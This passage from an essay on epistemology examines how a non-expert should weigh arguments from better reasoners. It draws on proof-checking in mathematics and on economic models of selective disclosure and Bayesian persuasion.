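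The listener must still have known, before hearing the argument, that the old belief was true. Fantl thinks that a belief's seeming plainly true can sometimes provide this knowledge, for instance when the feeling sums up a lifetime of experience. His examples are an atheist who can't answer the argument that the physical constants look designed for life, and a doubter of psychic powers who can't fault the statistics in their favour. But Velikovsky's theory seemed obvious to Alexander too, so Fantl needs a reason to trust the feeling when it supports the old belief but not when it supports the new argument. He answers that the listener may be good at judging the basis of the old belief and bad at judging the argument against it. That is plausible for motion, because people have far more practice at seeing things move than at reasoning about infinity. It is much less clear that anyone has comparable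 practice at telling whether there is a God.

### How to manufacture clarity

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives a further reason to distrust such feelings. He uses "clarity" to mean the feeling of understanding something, which people can have without understanding it. People can't investigate everything, so they need some sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they take clarity as that sign and keep thinking only while they are confused. Someone who can make a flawed argument feel clear can therefore get listeners to stop thinking before they find the flaw.

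Nguyen also explains how a manipulator can produce the feeling of understanding. When people come to understand something, they see how scattered facts connect, and afterwards they can easily classify new cases and explain them to others. A manipulator can offer the same pleasures with a few simple categories and a story that explains everything. Nguyen's example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who presented politics as a struggle between his own side and malevolent elites who controlled the media and the universities. A listener who accepted this had an instant explanation for every disagreement, and criticism from journalists seemed to confirm it. A manipulator can choose the most satisfying explanation because he doesn't have to fit it to the facts, as an honest theorist does. People also take clear explanation as a sign of expertise, so the same trick can mislead a listener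 who judges the speaker instead of the argument.

Nobody has to intend the deception. Nguyen describes a university where he had to enter his students' test scores in a database. The database automatically counted them as evidence that the department, and then the whole university, had met goals such as "Communication" and "Engagement". Seeing how each number supported the next gave him no reason to think the scores measured a good education.

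Some evidence supports part of this account. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe statements in a legible font, and have measured how far people overrate their understanding. Nguyen acknowledges that his central claim, that clarity leads people to stop inquiring, is a supposition that needs more empirical work. He recommends learning to be suspicious of ideas that are effortless and explain everything. But the explanation of 8051 as 90² − 7² is also effortless and satisfying, and it is correct. People who discounted every clear argument would trust both good and bad ones less, without getting any better at telling them apart. Nguyen avoids this problem by telling people to investigate such ideas further rather than reject them. That may not help an outmatched listener who has no test as easy as multiplication.

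### How surprising would it be to find no flaw?

These views rest on the principle that an argument should move listeners only so far as they would have found it less convincing had it been unsound. Fantl illustrates this with the question of whether a coin is weighted. One head is hardly any evidence that it is, because a fair coin often lands heads. A thousand heads in a row would be very strong evidence, because a fair coin almost never does that. Similarly, finding no flaw in an argument is strong evidence that it is sound only if the listener would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

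The principle implies that the same argument can destroy an expert's knowledge and leave an amateur's intact, which Fantl calls the epistemic efficacy of amateurism. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 98% sure of something, or 49 to 1, when each hears an argument against it and finds no flaw. Suppose also that the amateur would find no flaw in 90% of such arguments with true conclusions and 75% of those with false ones. Finding no flaw is then only 1.2 times as likely if the conclusion is true, and the amateur's confidence falls to 97.6%. If the expert would find no flaw in 90% of those with true conclusions but only 5% of those with false ones, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the expert's confidence falls to 73%. These percentages are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 for any listener who rarely notices mistakes.

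Fantl also argues that a very high proportion of apparently flawless arguments have false conclusions, because both sides of a controversy have such arguments and at most one side is right. If the two sides have equally many, the proportion is only half. But half is enough for his purpose, since an argument that is as easy to find for a falsehood as for a truth has a ratio of 1.

A ratio of 1.2 is still some evidence, and small amounts of evidence can add up. Ten independent arguments with that ratio would have a combined ratio of about 6.2, enough to reduce the amateur's confidence from 98% to 89%. Someone who ignored each argument for being weak would miss this cumulative effect. But arguments are rarely fully independent. If the amateur missed all ten flaws because of one gap in their knowledge, such as not understanding statistics, the tenth failure adds little to the evidence from the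 first.

### False beliefs get the same protection

A policy of not being moved also shields mistaken beliefs from good arguments. Alexander recognises this when he remarks that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. A believer in astrology who can't fault a statistical argument against it can reason just as Fantl's amateur does and remain unmoved.

Fantl's principle covers only people who know that an argument's conclusion is false. The believer in astrology doesn't know that the conclusion of an argument against astrology is false, because that conclusion is true. This answers the charge that the principle justifies everyone in being closed-minded. But it doesn't help people find out whether the principle covers them, since someone with a false belief usually thinks they know it. Fantl admits that he is much more comfortable with his own closed-mindedness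 than with other people's.

A defender can add that every policy protects some false beliefs, and that the alternative is worse for people whom any skilled talker can convince. Alexander calls learned helplessness a useful "social safety valve" for this reason. Whether learned helplessness reduces error overall depends on how often people's existing beliefs are true compared with the conclusions clever speakers urge on them. That comparison must vary between subjects and societies, and none of these writers measures it.

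### What the listener fails to learn

The patients in the *Gorgias* who refused surgery were, in effect, following this policy. It would have stopped the Assembly from choosing an orator as its physician, but it also kept these patients from taking good advice. Alexander concedes a broader drawback. He thinks people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

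Fantl's account leaves some room for learning, because amateurs can gain expertise. He advises academic writers to present the opposing case fully, partly because this teaches readers what they need to judge the writer's own argument. If readers who have learned this still find no flaw, they can't dismiss the argument so easily. This answer is good when there is time to teach, but Goldman's novice has to decide before becoming an expert.

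In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and argues that it also matters for forming a "critical identity". Huemer had already set later benefits aside. Becoming a better thinker in ten years may be an excellent reason for a student to think about gun control, but it is not a reason to believe the conclusion the student reaches today. Both points can be right, since a student can work through an argument for practice and still defer to experts about its conclusion.

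### Deference also takes judgement

The most damaging objection to Huemer is that his layperson has to decide whom to defer to. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable credulity itself entails critical thinking. A poll of astrologers, for example, would find wide agreement that astrology works. They may be intelligent and have studied it for years, which meets two of Huemer's requirements for experts. He also requires them to be well informed, but the layperson can't judge that without some view about astrology.

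Huemer could reply that choosing between institutions is usually easier than choosing between arguments. Alexander can find out who holds a chair in archaeology without knowing anything about the Bronze Age. Deference then takes less judgement, but still some, because he must already think that universities appoint people who know their subjects. Huemer also allows people to think for themselves when they have good reason to believe the experts are biased or have not seriously tried to assess the evidence. That exception is sensible, but people who reject a consensus nearly always believe it applies to them.

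Huemer grants that most philosophers favour critical thinking over credulity, so a layperson who followed his advice and deferred to them would reject his thesis. He replies that he is addressing philosophers, who can judge the argument on its merits and, if it convinces them, pass the conclusion on. Until they do, the problem remains for laypeople.

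## Checking each step and understanding the whole

When a listener finds no flaw in an argument, how much this should count in the argument's favor depends on how she looked for one. She may have checked the steps one by one or tried to understand the whole. Mathematical proofs are useful for comparing the two methods because the reader has to take so little on trust.

### Long chains of reasoning

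Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, compares a long deduction to a chain. Nobody can see all the links at a glance, but someone who has followed the chain and remembers that each link joins the next knows that the last is connected to the first. The weakness of this method is that it relies on memory. In Rules VII and XI, Descartes supposes that someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. That person doesn't yet see how A relates to E, and can't work it out without remembering all four results. Descartes advises running through them repeatedly, until the person can pass from first to last so quickly that they hardly rely on memory and seem to see the whole chain at once.

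Going through an argument repeatedly is a good remedy for forgetting, but it does little about misjudgement. Someone who has misjudged how one step relates to the next will probably miss the mistake as easily the tenth time as the first, and may grow more confident that the step is right.

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, grants that the rules of mathematics are certain, but points out that the people who apply them make mistakes. Even an expert doesn't fully trust a new proof at first. His confidence grows each time he runs over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world does. For long sums, merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. For example, a merchant might add up a table by rows and then by columns. If the totals differ, there is a mistake somewhere, even if each addition looked right.

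Hume also argues, more radically, that after judging how reliable we are, we should doubt that judgement, then doubt the doubt, and so on until no confidence remains. The philosopher David Stove, quoted in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, called this "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". It does seem to fail, because doubt about an estimate need not lower it. A person who thinks she is right 90% of the time may be unsure of the figure, but the true one could as easily be 95% as 85%. The point about long sums doesn't depend on this argument. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, regards the regress as a corollary of Hume's earlier and more interesting argument about deduction.

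Tyler Burge, whose principle of trust Goldman quotes, defends long proofs in a different way. He argues that memory normally just keeps earlier results available. A reader at line 40 who relies on line 3 doesn't add the premise "I remember proving line 3", so her reasons are still purely mathematical. Burge thinks other people's words can similarly pass a result from one mind to another. But his argument is only about the kind of reasons the reader has, and she can have purely mathematical reasons for a conclusion and still be quite likely to have missed an error.

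### How errors accumulate

Suppose that one step in 1,000 is wrong, and that a reader who checks every step catches 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that a given step is wrong and escapes her is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one mistake escapes her in n steps is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This is about 2% for a 200-step argument and about 63% for a 10,000-step argument. The reader is equally careful in both cases, but finding no flaw in the longer argument should reassure her much less.

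The formula assumes that making or missing a mistake in one step does not affect the chance of doing so in another. Real mistakes often cluster, for instance when an author misuses a definition throughout. If the same total number of hidden mistakes in 10,000-step arguments came in groups of ten, only about one argument in ten would contain any.

Independence also matters when someone else checks the argument. If a second reader catches 90% of whatever the first one missed, the 63% falls to just under 10%. But if both readers learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, the figure may hardly fall at all. Someone rereading her own proof has a similar problem, which limits how much confidence she should gain from it.

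The figure of 1 in 1,000 also applies only to steps of a certain size. According to the standard view of rigour, doubts about a proof are doubts about whether one could translate it into a fully formal text, which may have far more steps than the printed proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, traces this view largely to Bourbaki, a French group of mathematicians. People usually don't carry out these formal derivations, and Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that because they are so long, their supposed existence can't at present add to anyone's confidence in a theorem.

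A hidden mistake doesn't always make the conclusion false. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 10,000 pages. The proof almost certainly contains some invalid steps, but Easwaran thinks there is good reason to believe that mathematicians could fix them. They would, however, need to know what each step was for in order to repair it.

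### Grasping the plan

The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem led to a debate about the surveyability of proofs. In that debate, *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) distinguishes local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can go through its steps one by one, and globally surveyable if a person can understand it as a whole. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds an intermediate kind, in which a reader grasps the steps in groups.

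Understanding a proof as a whole takes more than running through its steps quickly. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know both whether the steps are correct and why they come in one order rather than another. Hamami and Morris propose that a reader understands a proof when she has rationally reconstructed its plan, a tree of tasks. For example, to show that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, an author might plan to show it for even n, show it for odd n, and combine the results. Each task divides further until only direct inferences remain. The reader has to recover this tree and work out for herself why each choice made sense. The more of the plan she recovers, the better she understands the proof.

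Their main example is a proof that James McKay published in 1959, which is easy to check but hard to understand. A group is a collection of elements with a kind of multiplication in which every element has an inverse. McKay proves that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, it also divides the number of solutions to xᵖ = 1. He starts with all lists of p elements whose product is 1, and counts two lists as equivalent if rotating one gives the other. A reader can confirm every line without understanding why he starts with these lists.

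McKay's introduction explains it with the case p = 2. Suppose a group has an even number of elements. Each element a has exactly one inverse b, so the number of pairs (a, b) with product 1 is also even. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so pairs of different elements come in twos. That leaves an even number of pairs with a = b, and each of these gives a solution to x² = 1. McKay's proof generalises this by replacing pairs with lists and swaps with rotations.

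A reader can understand a proof she would never have found, provided that someone gives her good hints, because it is much easier to see why a choice makes sense after a hint than to think of it. Without hints, the demand that she work out each choice for herself may seem too strict when she faces a superior reasoner, since a person who could do that could almost have written the proof. Descartes was stricter still. He held that remembering other people's proofs doesn't make someone a mathematician without the ability to solve problems.

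A reader who depends on hints may also mistake a feeling of clarity for understanding, as Nguyen warns. The logician Jeremy Avigad's account, which Hamami and Morris discuss, offers some protection because it treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as outlining the proof, giving examples, and saying where the proof needs each assumption and what goes wrong without it. A reader can test her understanding by trying to do these things.

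In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) says he thinks mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. He says people are usually not very good at checking formal correctness but are quite good at detecting potential weaknesses. He bases this on long experience rather than measurement, and he had a stake in the matter. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised intuitive mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example.

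### All horses are the same colour

An overview can reveal an error that a reader misses when checking the steps, as in a well-known false proof that all the horses in any group are the same colour. The proof uses induction, which means proving a claim for the number 1 and then showing that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

A single horse is the same colour as itself. Now suppose that in every group of n horses, all the horses are the same colour, and take a group of n + 1. Without the first horse, the remaining n are the same colour, by assumption. Without the last horse, the remaining n are also the same colour. The horses in the middle belong to both groups of n, so the first and last horses both match them, and all n + 1 horses are the same colour.

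If the reader imagines five horses, every line of the proof seems right. The step from two horses to three also works, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three match. The proof fails only at the step from one horse to two, where there is no horse in the middle to match both. A reader who checked one of the 99 steps between 1 and 100 horses at random would have only a 1 in 99 chance of picking the bad one.

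A perfect step-checker would find the error, since the line about the middle horses must hold for every n and is false when n is 1. But someone who understands how the proof works can see that there is an error before finding it. The proof uses nothing about horses or colours, so if it worked it would also show that all people have the same birthday. They can then look for the error by following the argument with one black horse and one white horse. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) calls a counterexample global if it refutes the claim and local if it refutes a step in the proof. The two horses refute both the claim and a step. This example is easy, however, because everyone already knows that horses differ in colour. If the conclusion were unfamiliar, the reader would have less reason to try such a small case.

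### A convincing outline with a gap

Understanding the outline of an argument can also make a reader overconfident. For example, there is a plausible argument that every odd number above 1 is either prime or the sum of a prime and twice a square, as 9 is 7 + 2 × 1². Larger numbers leave more squares to try, and primes become rarer only slowly. Yet the claim first fails at 5,777, which is 53 × 109. There are 53 squares to try, and about one in four odd numbers up to that size is prime, so one would expect roughly 13 of the squares to work, but none does.

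The outline correctly explains why such sums are common. But an expected 13 successes doesn't guarantee that there will always be at least one, and a reader carefully checking each step would stop there. If the 53 attempts were independent, each with a one-in-four chance of success, they would all fail only about once in four million times. They aren't independent, because each starts from the same number and subtracts twice a square.

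Experts who judge a proof by its high-level ideas can miss gaps too. Thurston reports that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of such ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Checkers then found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right about the theorem and largely right about the approach, but they had not seen the gap from the ideas alone. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complain that Thurston draws attention away from the written record. Their complaint matters especially for outsiders, who can't ask the experts to explain their ideas and may have only the written proof.

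### False premises and missing evidence

An argument can pass both kinds of check and still have a false conclusion. In Hardwig's laetrile example, neither check would reveal that the researcher had misreported the trials. Proofs about practical matters have the same weakness. Fallis, a philosopher whose work Easwaran answers, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of possible bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

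Easwaran argues that mathematicians limit how much they take on trust by accepting only transferable proofs. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author or knowing how the author found them. The proof may leave gaps that experts can fill, and experts may take distant results on trust if those have transferable proofs too. Easwaran offers this mainly as a description of what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they should insist on it. Whether a proof is transferable also depends on who the experts are. Thurston could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. Both explanations might leave a novice unconvinced.

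Easwaran's example of a non-transferable proof uses a test for primes developed by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin. If a number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will reveal this when used in the test, so the chance that ten randomly picked numbers all fail to reveal it is less than one in a million. Someone who picks the numbers herself gets excellent evidence, but a reader who sees only the ten calculations has to trust that the author picked at random. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, but 18 of the 90 smaller numbers fail to reveal that it isn't prime, so an author could make it look prime by choosing ten of those 18.

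The reader could confirm all ten calculations and fully understand how the test works, and would still be misled by what the author left out. If a deductive argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true no matter what was left out. But when evidence only makes a conclusion probable, the omitted evidence can greatly change how probable it is. If a company reports three favourable trials of a drug and omits seven unfavourable ones, a doctor may find nothing wrong with any of the three. To allow for the missing seven, she has to think about how the company chose which trials to report.

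## Mathematical models of an advocate who withholds evidence

A company that reports three favourable trials and omits seven others has said nothing false, but it can still badly mislead a doctor. This is selective presentation, which means showing only the true evidence that favours one's conclusion. Economists have modelled it since about 1980, often with salesmen in mind.

### Three readings of the same studies

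Suppose an advocate for a drug has ten independent studies. Each has a 0.8 chance of being positive if the drug works and a 0.4 chance if it does not. The advocate shows three positive studies to a listener who started with even odds that the drug works.

If she ignores the fact that the advocate chose which studies to show her, she treats each study as twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, since 0.8/0.4 is 2. Three such studies give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and she becomes 89% sure that the drug works.

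A second listener knows that there are ten studies and that the advocate shows three positive ones whenever he has them. All she has learned is that at least three of the ten were positive. The chance of exactly k positives is the number of ways to pick k studies from ten, times pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where p is 0.8 or 0.4. She subtracts the chances of zero, one and two positives from 1:

- if the drug works, 1 − 0.0000001 − 0.000004 − 0.00007 = 0.9999
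- if it does not, 1 − 0.006 − 0.040 − 0.121 = 0.833

The likelihood ratio is 0.9999/0.833, or about 1.2, and her confidence rises only from 50% to 55%.

A third listener infers that the seven hidden studies were negative. Each negative study has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, so her combined ratio is 8 × (1/3)⁷, or about 0.004. She gives the drug less than a half-percent chance of working.

Each listener would be right about a different advocate. The first would be right if the advocate had only three studies, or had picked three without looking at the results. The second would be right if he always stopped at three, and the third if he would have shown any fourth positive study he had. A listener cannot tell from the three studies which advocate she is facing. An advocate who always stops at three can, 83% of the time, make the first listener 89% sure that a useless drug works.

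### How silence gives the advocate away

The third listener's reading looks paranoid, but under certain conditions it is the only stable one. Suppose the advocate can show as many studies as he likes, and the listener knows that he has ten. If he shows them all, the likelihood ratio depends on how many are positive:

| Positive studies out of ten | Likelihood ratio if he shows all ten |
|---|---|
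| 10 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 171 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.004 |

Suppose the listener at first uses a likelihood ratio of 1.2 whenever she sees only three positive studies. An advocate with seven or more positives does better to show everything, since even seven gives a ratio of 4.7. Only advocates with three to six positives will therefore show three alone. The probability of having three to six is 0.12 if the drug works and 0.78 if it does not, so once the listener realises this she should use 0.12/0.78, or about 0.16.

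Then an advocate with six positives also prefers to show everything, because 0.79 is more than 0.16. Without him the ratio falls to 0.05, so the advocate with five positives does better by showing everything, which gives him 0.13. Without him it falls to 0.014, and the advocate with four does better by showing everything, at 0.022. That leaves only the advocate with exactly three positives, and the listener uses 0.004. Economists call this process unravelling. Both sides can work through it in their heads, so the advocate can foresee it and disclose everything at once.

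Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and acknowledged that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product. He may report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he can't misreport them. He can always reveal everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's estimates must average out to her initial estimate whatever his reporting policy, so the average is the same under his chosen reports as under full disclosure. Since his chosen report never leaves her with a lower estimate than full disclosure would, the two estimates must be equal in every case, and he gains nothing by withholding data.

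Vague statements don't help the seller either. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer can infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much, since otherwise the seller would have said so.

### What unravelling requires

The buyer must know what the salesman wants her to believe, and must take his motives into account. He must be unable to lie, perhaps because she can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Showing evidence must cost him nothing. The most demanding condition is that she must, as Milgrom points out, in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In the drug example, she has to know that there are ten studies and that the advocate has the results.

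The buyer also has to respond to what she hears. Milgrom describes another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so he says nothing informative. Milgrom rejects this outcome because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise, relevant information. A listener who refuses to be moved by clever arguments similarly gives an honest advocate no reason to bring good evidence. Milgrom's objection applies less to a novice, who may be unable to tell whether the information is precise.

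A listener may also not have time for ten studies. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman left out is no better than the worst item he showed. If he shows fewer than k, she assumes the worst about everything else.

How much she learns from this depends on the data. If each study reports how many more patients recovered with the drug, and the third best result is 2%, she knows that the other seven were no better than 2%. If the third best is 20%, the others could have been anything up to 20%. When studies are simply positive or negative, she learns nothing about the rest, because every possible result is no better than positive, and she is back to a ratio of 1.2. A listener with little time can therefore counter an advocate who shows too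 few items, but can't fully correct for his choice of which ones to show.

### When the advocate may have nothing to hide

Milgrom mentions the possibility that the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has, but doesn't explore it. Ronald Dye analysed such a case in 1985, in which investors are unsure whether a manager has any information to disclose. Silence might then mean bad news or no news, so an advocate with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

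Suppose ten studies were planned, but each had only a 50% chance of being finished, whether or not the drug works. The advocate shows every positive result and hides every negative one. If the drug works, the listener hears nothing about a given study with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. Silence about a study therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, while a disclosed negative result has a ratio of 0.33. Hiding a negative result thus hurts the advocate's case less than showing it, even when the listener knows that the advocate hides them.

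Three positive studies and seven silences now give a ratio of 8 × 0.75⁷, or about 1.07. A rational listener assigns this ratio whether the advocate finished only three studies, all positive, or finished all ten and is hiding seven failures. If she knew every result, she would assign 8 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Her judgments are correct on average, but she trusts the first advocate too little and the second too much.

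The ratio depends heavily on how likely the listener thinks it is that each study was finished. If each study had a 10% chance of being finished, the ratio would be 5.9. With a 90% chance, it would be 0.025. Extreme scepticism is no longer safe, because a listener who always assumed the worst would use a ratio of 0.004 in each case and reject many drugs that work.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar seller, whose test of a product sometimes gives no clear result. He announces high quality when he finds it and otherwise stays silent, so buyers think a poor product is slightly better than it is. According to the paper, some information always stays hidden in equilibrium in such cases.

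*Strategic Argumentation* examines whether a rational model can explain why biased experts sometimes mention facts against their own side when the listener doesn't know their preferences. One possible reason is that an honest adviser would mention some drawbacks, so a partisan who mentions none reveals his bias. If so, a speaker's admission of a weakness doesn't prove to a novice that he is candid, since the speaker may have chosen which weakness to admit.

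*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) finds that evidence may mislead a court when the litigant who discloses it has private information that is strong relative to the document's "face-value signal", which corresponds to the ratio of 8 in the drug example. An advocate who has read seven unfavourable studies has strong private information, and his decision to produce the other three depends on it.

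### Competition between advocates

An opponent may show the negative studies that an advocate hides. Suppose a rival company has the same ten studies and wants the listener to reject the drug. It shows the seven negatives, and even a listener who has never thought about selection reaches the right ratio of 0.004 by taking all ten at face value.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties leads them to disclose what they know. A decision maker may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences, because her scepticism can force disclosure. If she lacks either advantage, competition is not generally enough. But it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently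 opposed, or if she is trying to promote the parties' welfare. In other settings, she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

The condition about opposed interests is easy to overlook because rivals can still share an interest in withholding a fact. Two companies that sell similar drugs compete with each other, but neither wants patients to hear about a side effect that both drugs have. A patient who listens to both companies argue may not learn the most important fact. Two experts from the same profession may likewise disagree about a treatment while sharing an interest in not questioning the profession's methods.

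Limits on time weaken the protection even when interests are fully opposed. Suppose each side may show only three studies. If from three to seven of the ten were positive, the listener sees three positives and three negatives. Taken at face value, these give a likelihood ratio of 8 × (1/3)³, or about 0.3. All ten studies together would give 4.7, favouring the drug, if seven were positive, and 0.004, counting heavily against it, if three were, but the listener could not tell these two cases apart from the debate.

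Adding advocates can leave the person judging the evidence worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosure is costly, because each advocate may reveal less when others reveal more. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. Each can also question the other to persuade the court that evidence is missing. Without suitable safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

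These results support part of Goldman's preference for full debates over one-sided speeches. An opponent with the same information can reveal what a speaker left out, which the novice could not do alone. But the benefit depends on what the opponent knows and wants, and a novice watching the debate may not know either of these.

### What people do in the laboratory

Unravelling requires a listener to ask what an advocate would have done with better evidence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that, without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

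The senders' behaviour made sense given these receivers. The amount they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. The theory therefore seems to fail here mainly because of the receivers. In the drug example, an advocate with six positive studies discloses everything only if the listener would otherwise think worse of him than the full record justifies. If she still uses 8, he should keep showing three.

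Feedback can teach players what an advocate's silence means, because they learn the answer after each round and see when they have guessed too high. It may not help a novice much outside such games. For example, a patient who chooses an operation seldom learns how the drug would have worked for her, and may never face the same choice again.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a later experiment that compared senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more unfavourable information. They expected receivers who heard about only one attribute to be more suspicious about the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious, which suggests they did not recognise that disclosing one attribute was evidence about the one left out. A listener needs to make a similar inference when an advocate talks at length about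 a drug's benefits and never mentions its safety.

These games mainly concern whether a sender discloses what he has. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ten studies, in which senders choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. It separates selection (choosing the most favourable items) from concealment (showing less than one could). The results confirm the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggest that selection is a larger problem than concealment. This fits Milgrom's model of the busy buyer, in which a sceptical buyer penalises an advocate who shows too little but can't stop him from choosing the best of what he has.

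The experiments show that even in simple settings, people can fail to be skeptical enough when a speaker withholds information. They don't measure the size of this error outside the laboratory, where evidence is harder to interpret and speakers have reputations to protect. Listeners might be more suspicious of a drug company than of a stranger in an experiment.

### Evidence the novice cannot list

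In a disclosure game, the receiver knows roughly what the sender could have said, but a novice listening to a better reasoner usually does not. This matters because the value of three favourable items depends heavily on how many the speaker had to choose from. If an advocate shows three positive studies whenever he can, the likelihood ratio is 8 when he has three studies, 4.6 with four, 3.0 with five, 1.2 with ten and 1.004 with twenty.

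If the novice thinks the advocate is equally likely to have three or ten studies, she has to average the probabilities before dividing, rather than average the ratios of 8 and 1.2. If the drug works, the chance of seeing three positives is the average of 0.512 and 0.9999, or 0.756. If it doesn't, the chance is the average of 0.064 and 0.833, or 0.448. The ratio is only about 1.7, because an advocate with a useless drug is far more likely to have three positives to show if he has ten studies than if he has three.

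The same reasoning suggests why skill can make a speaker's evidence less informative. Someone who knows a subject well, or an AI system that can search a large literature, has more true facts to choose from and is better at finding those that favour a given side. Three good points from such a speaker may therefore deserve less weight than the same three from a speaker who knows little else. But if a highly skilled advocate can find only one weak point for a conclusion, that is some evidence against it. A novice can use this evidence only if they recognise that the point is weak and know that the advocate was trying to make a strong case.

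The judge can ask the advocate how many studies there are and what the others showed. He may be less willing to lie than to leave something out, but she still relies on his honesty or on the chance that someone will catch him if he lies. She could learn how many trials to ask about from a public register that lists them before they begin. There is no comparable list of the objections a philosopher thought of and left out, or of the analogies an advocate tried before finding one that worked. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, the advocate can commit to reporting whatever a test shows, but he may still be able to choose the test.

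## Mathematical models of an advocate who chooses the test or the interpretation

An advocate who must report every result can still choose what to test. A prosecutor, for example, chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far such choices can influence a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the advocate wants. In its model, known as Bayesian persuasion, the advocate (the "sender") commits in advance to a way of producing evidence for the listener (the "receiver").

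### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever his investigation finds.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

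| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminated | 30 | 30 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She does so even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is correct, because the odds of guilt start at 3 to 7 and an incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7), or 7/3, which makes the odds even.

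The prosecutor can't improve on this design. If the test incriminated 31 innocent people, only 30 of the 61 incriminated defendants would be guilty, and the judge would convict none of them. If it cleared one guilty person, the prosecutor would lose that conviction and could also get one fewer innocent person convicted.

### Why he cannot get more than 60%

The judge's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present belief, as with the estimates of Milgrom's buyer. If she expected to be more confident of guilt on average tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her present belief. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so if c is the share of defendants she convicts, 0.5 × c can't exceed 0.3, and c can't exceed 0.6.

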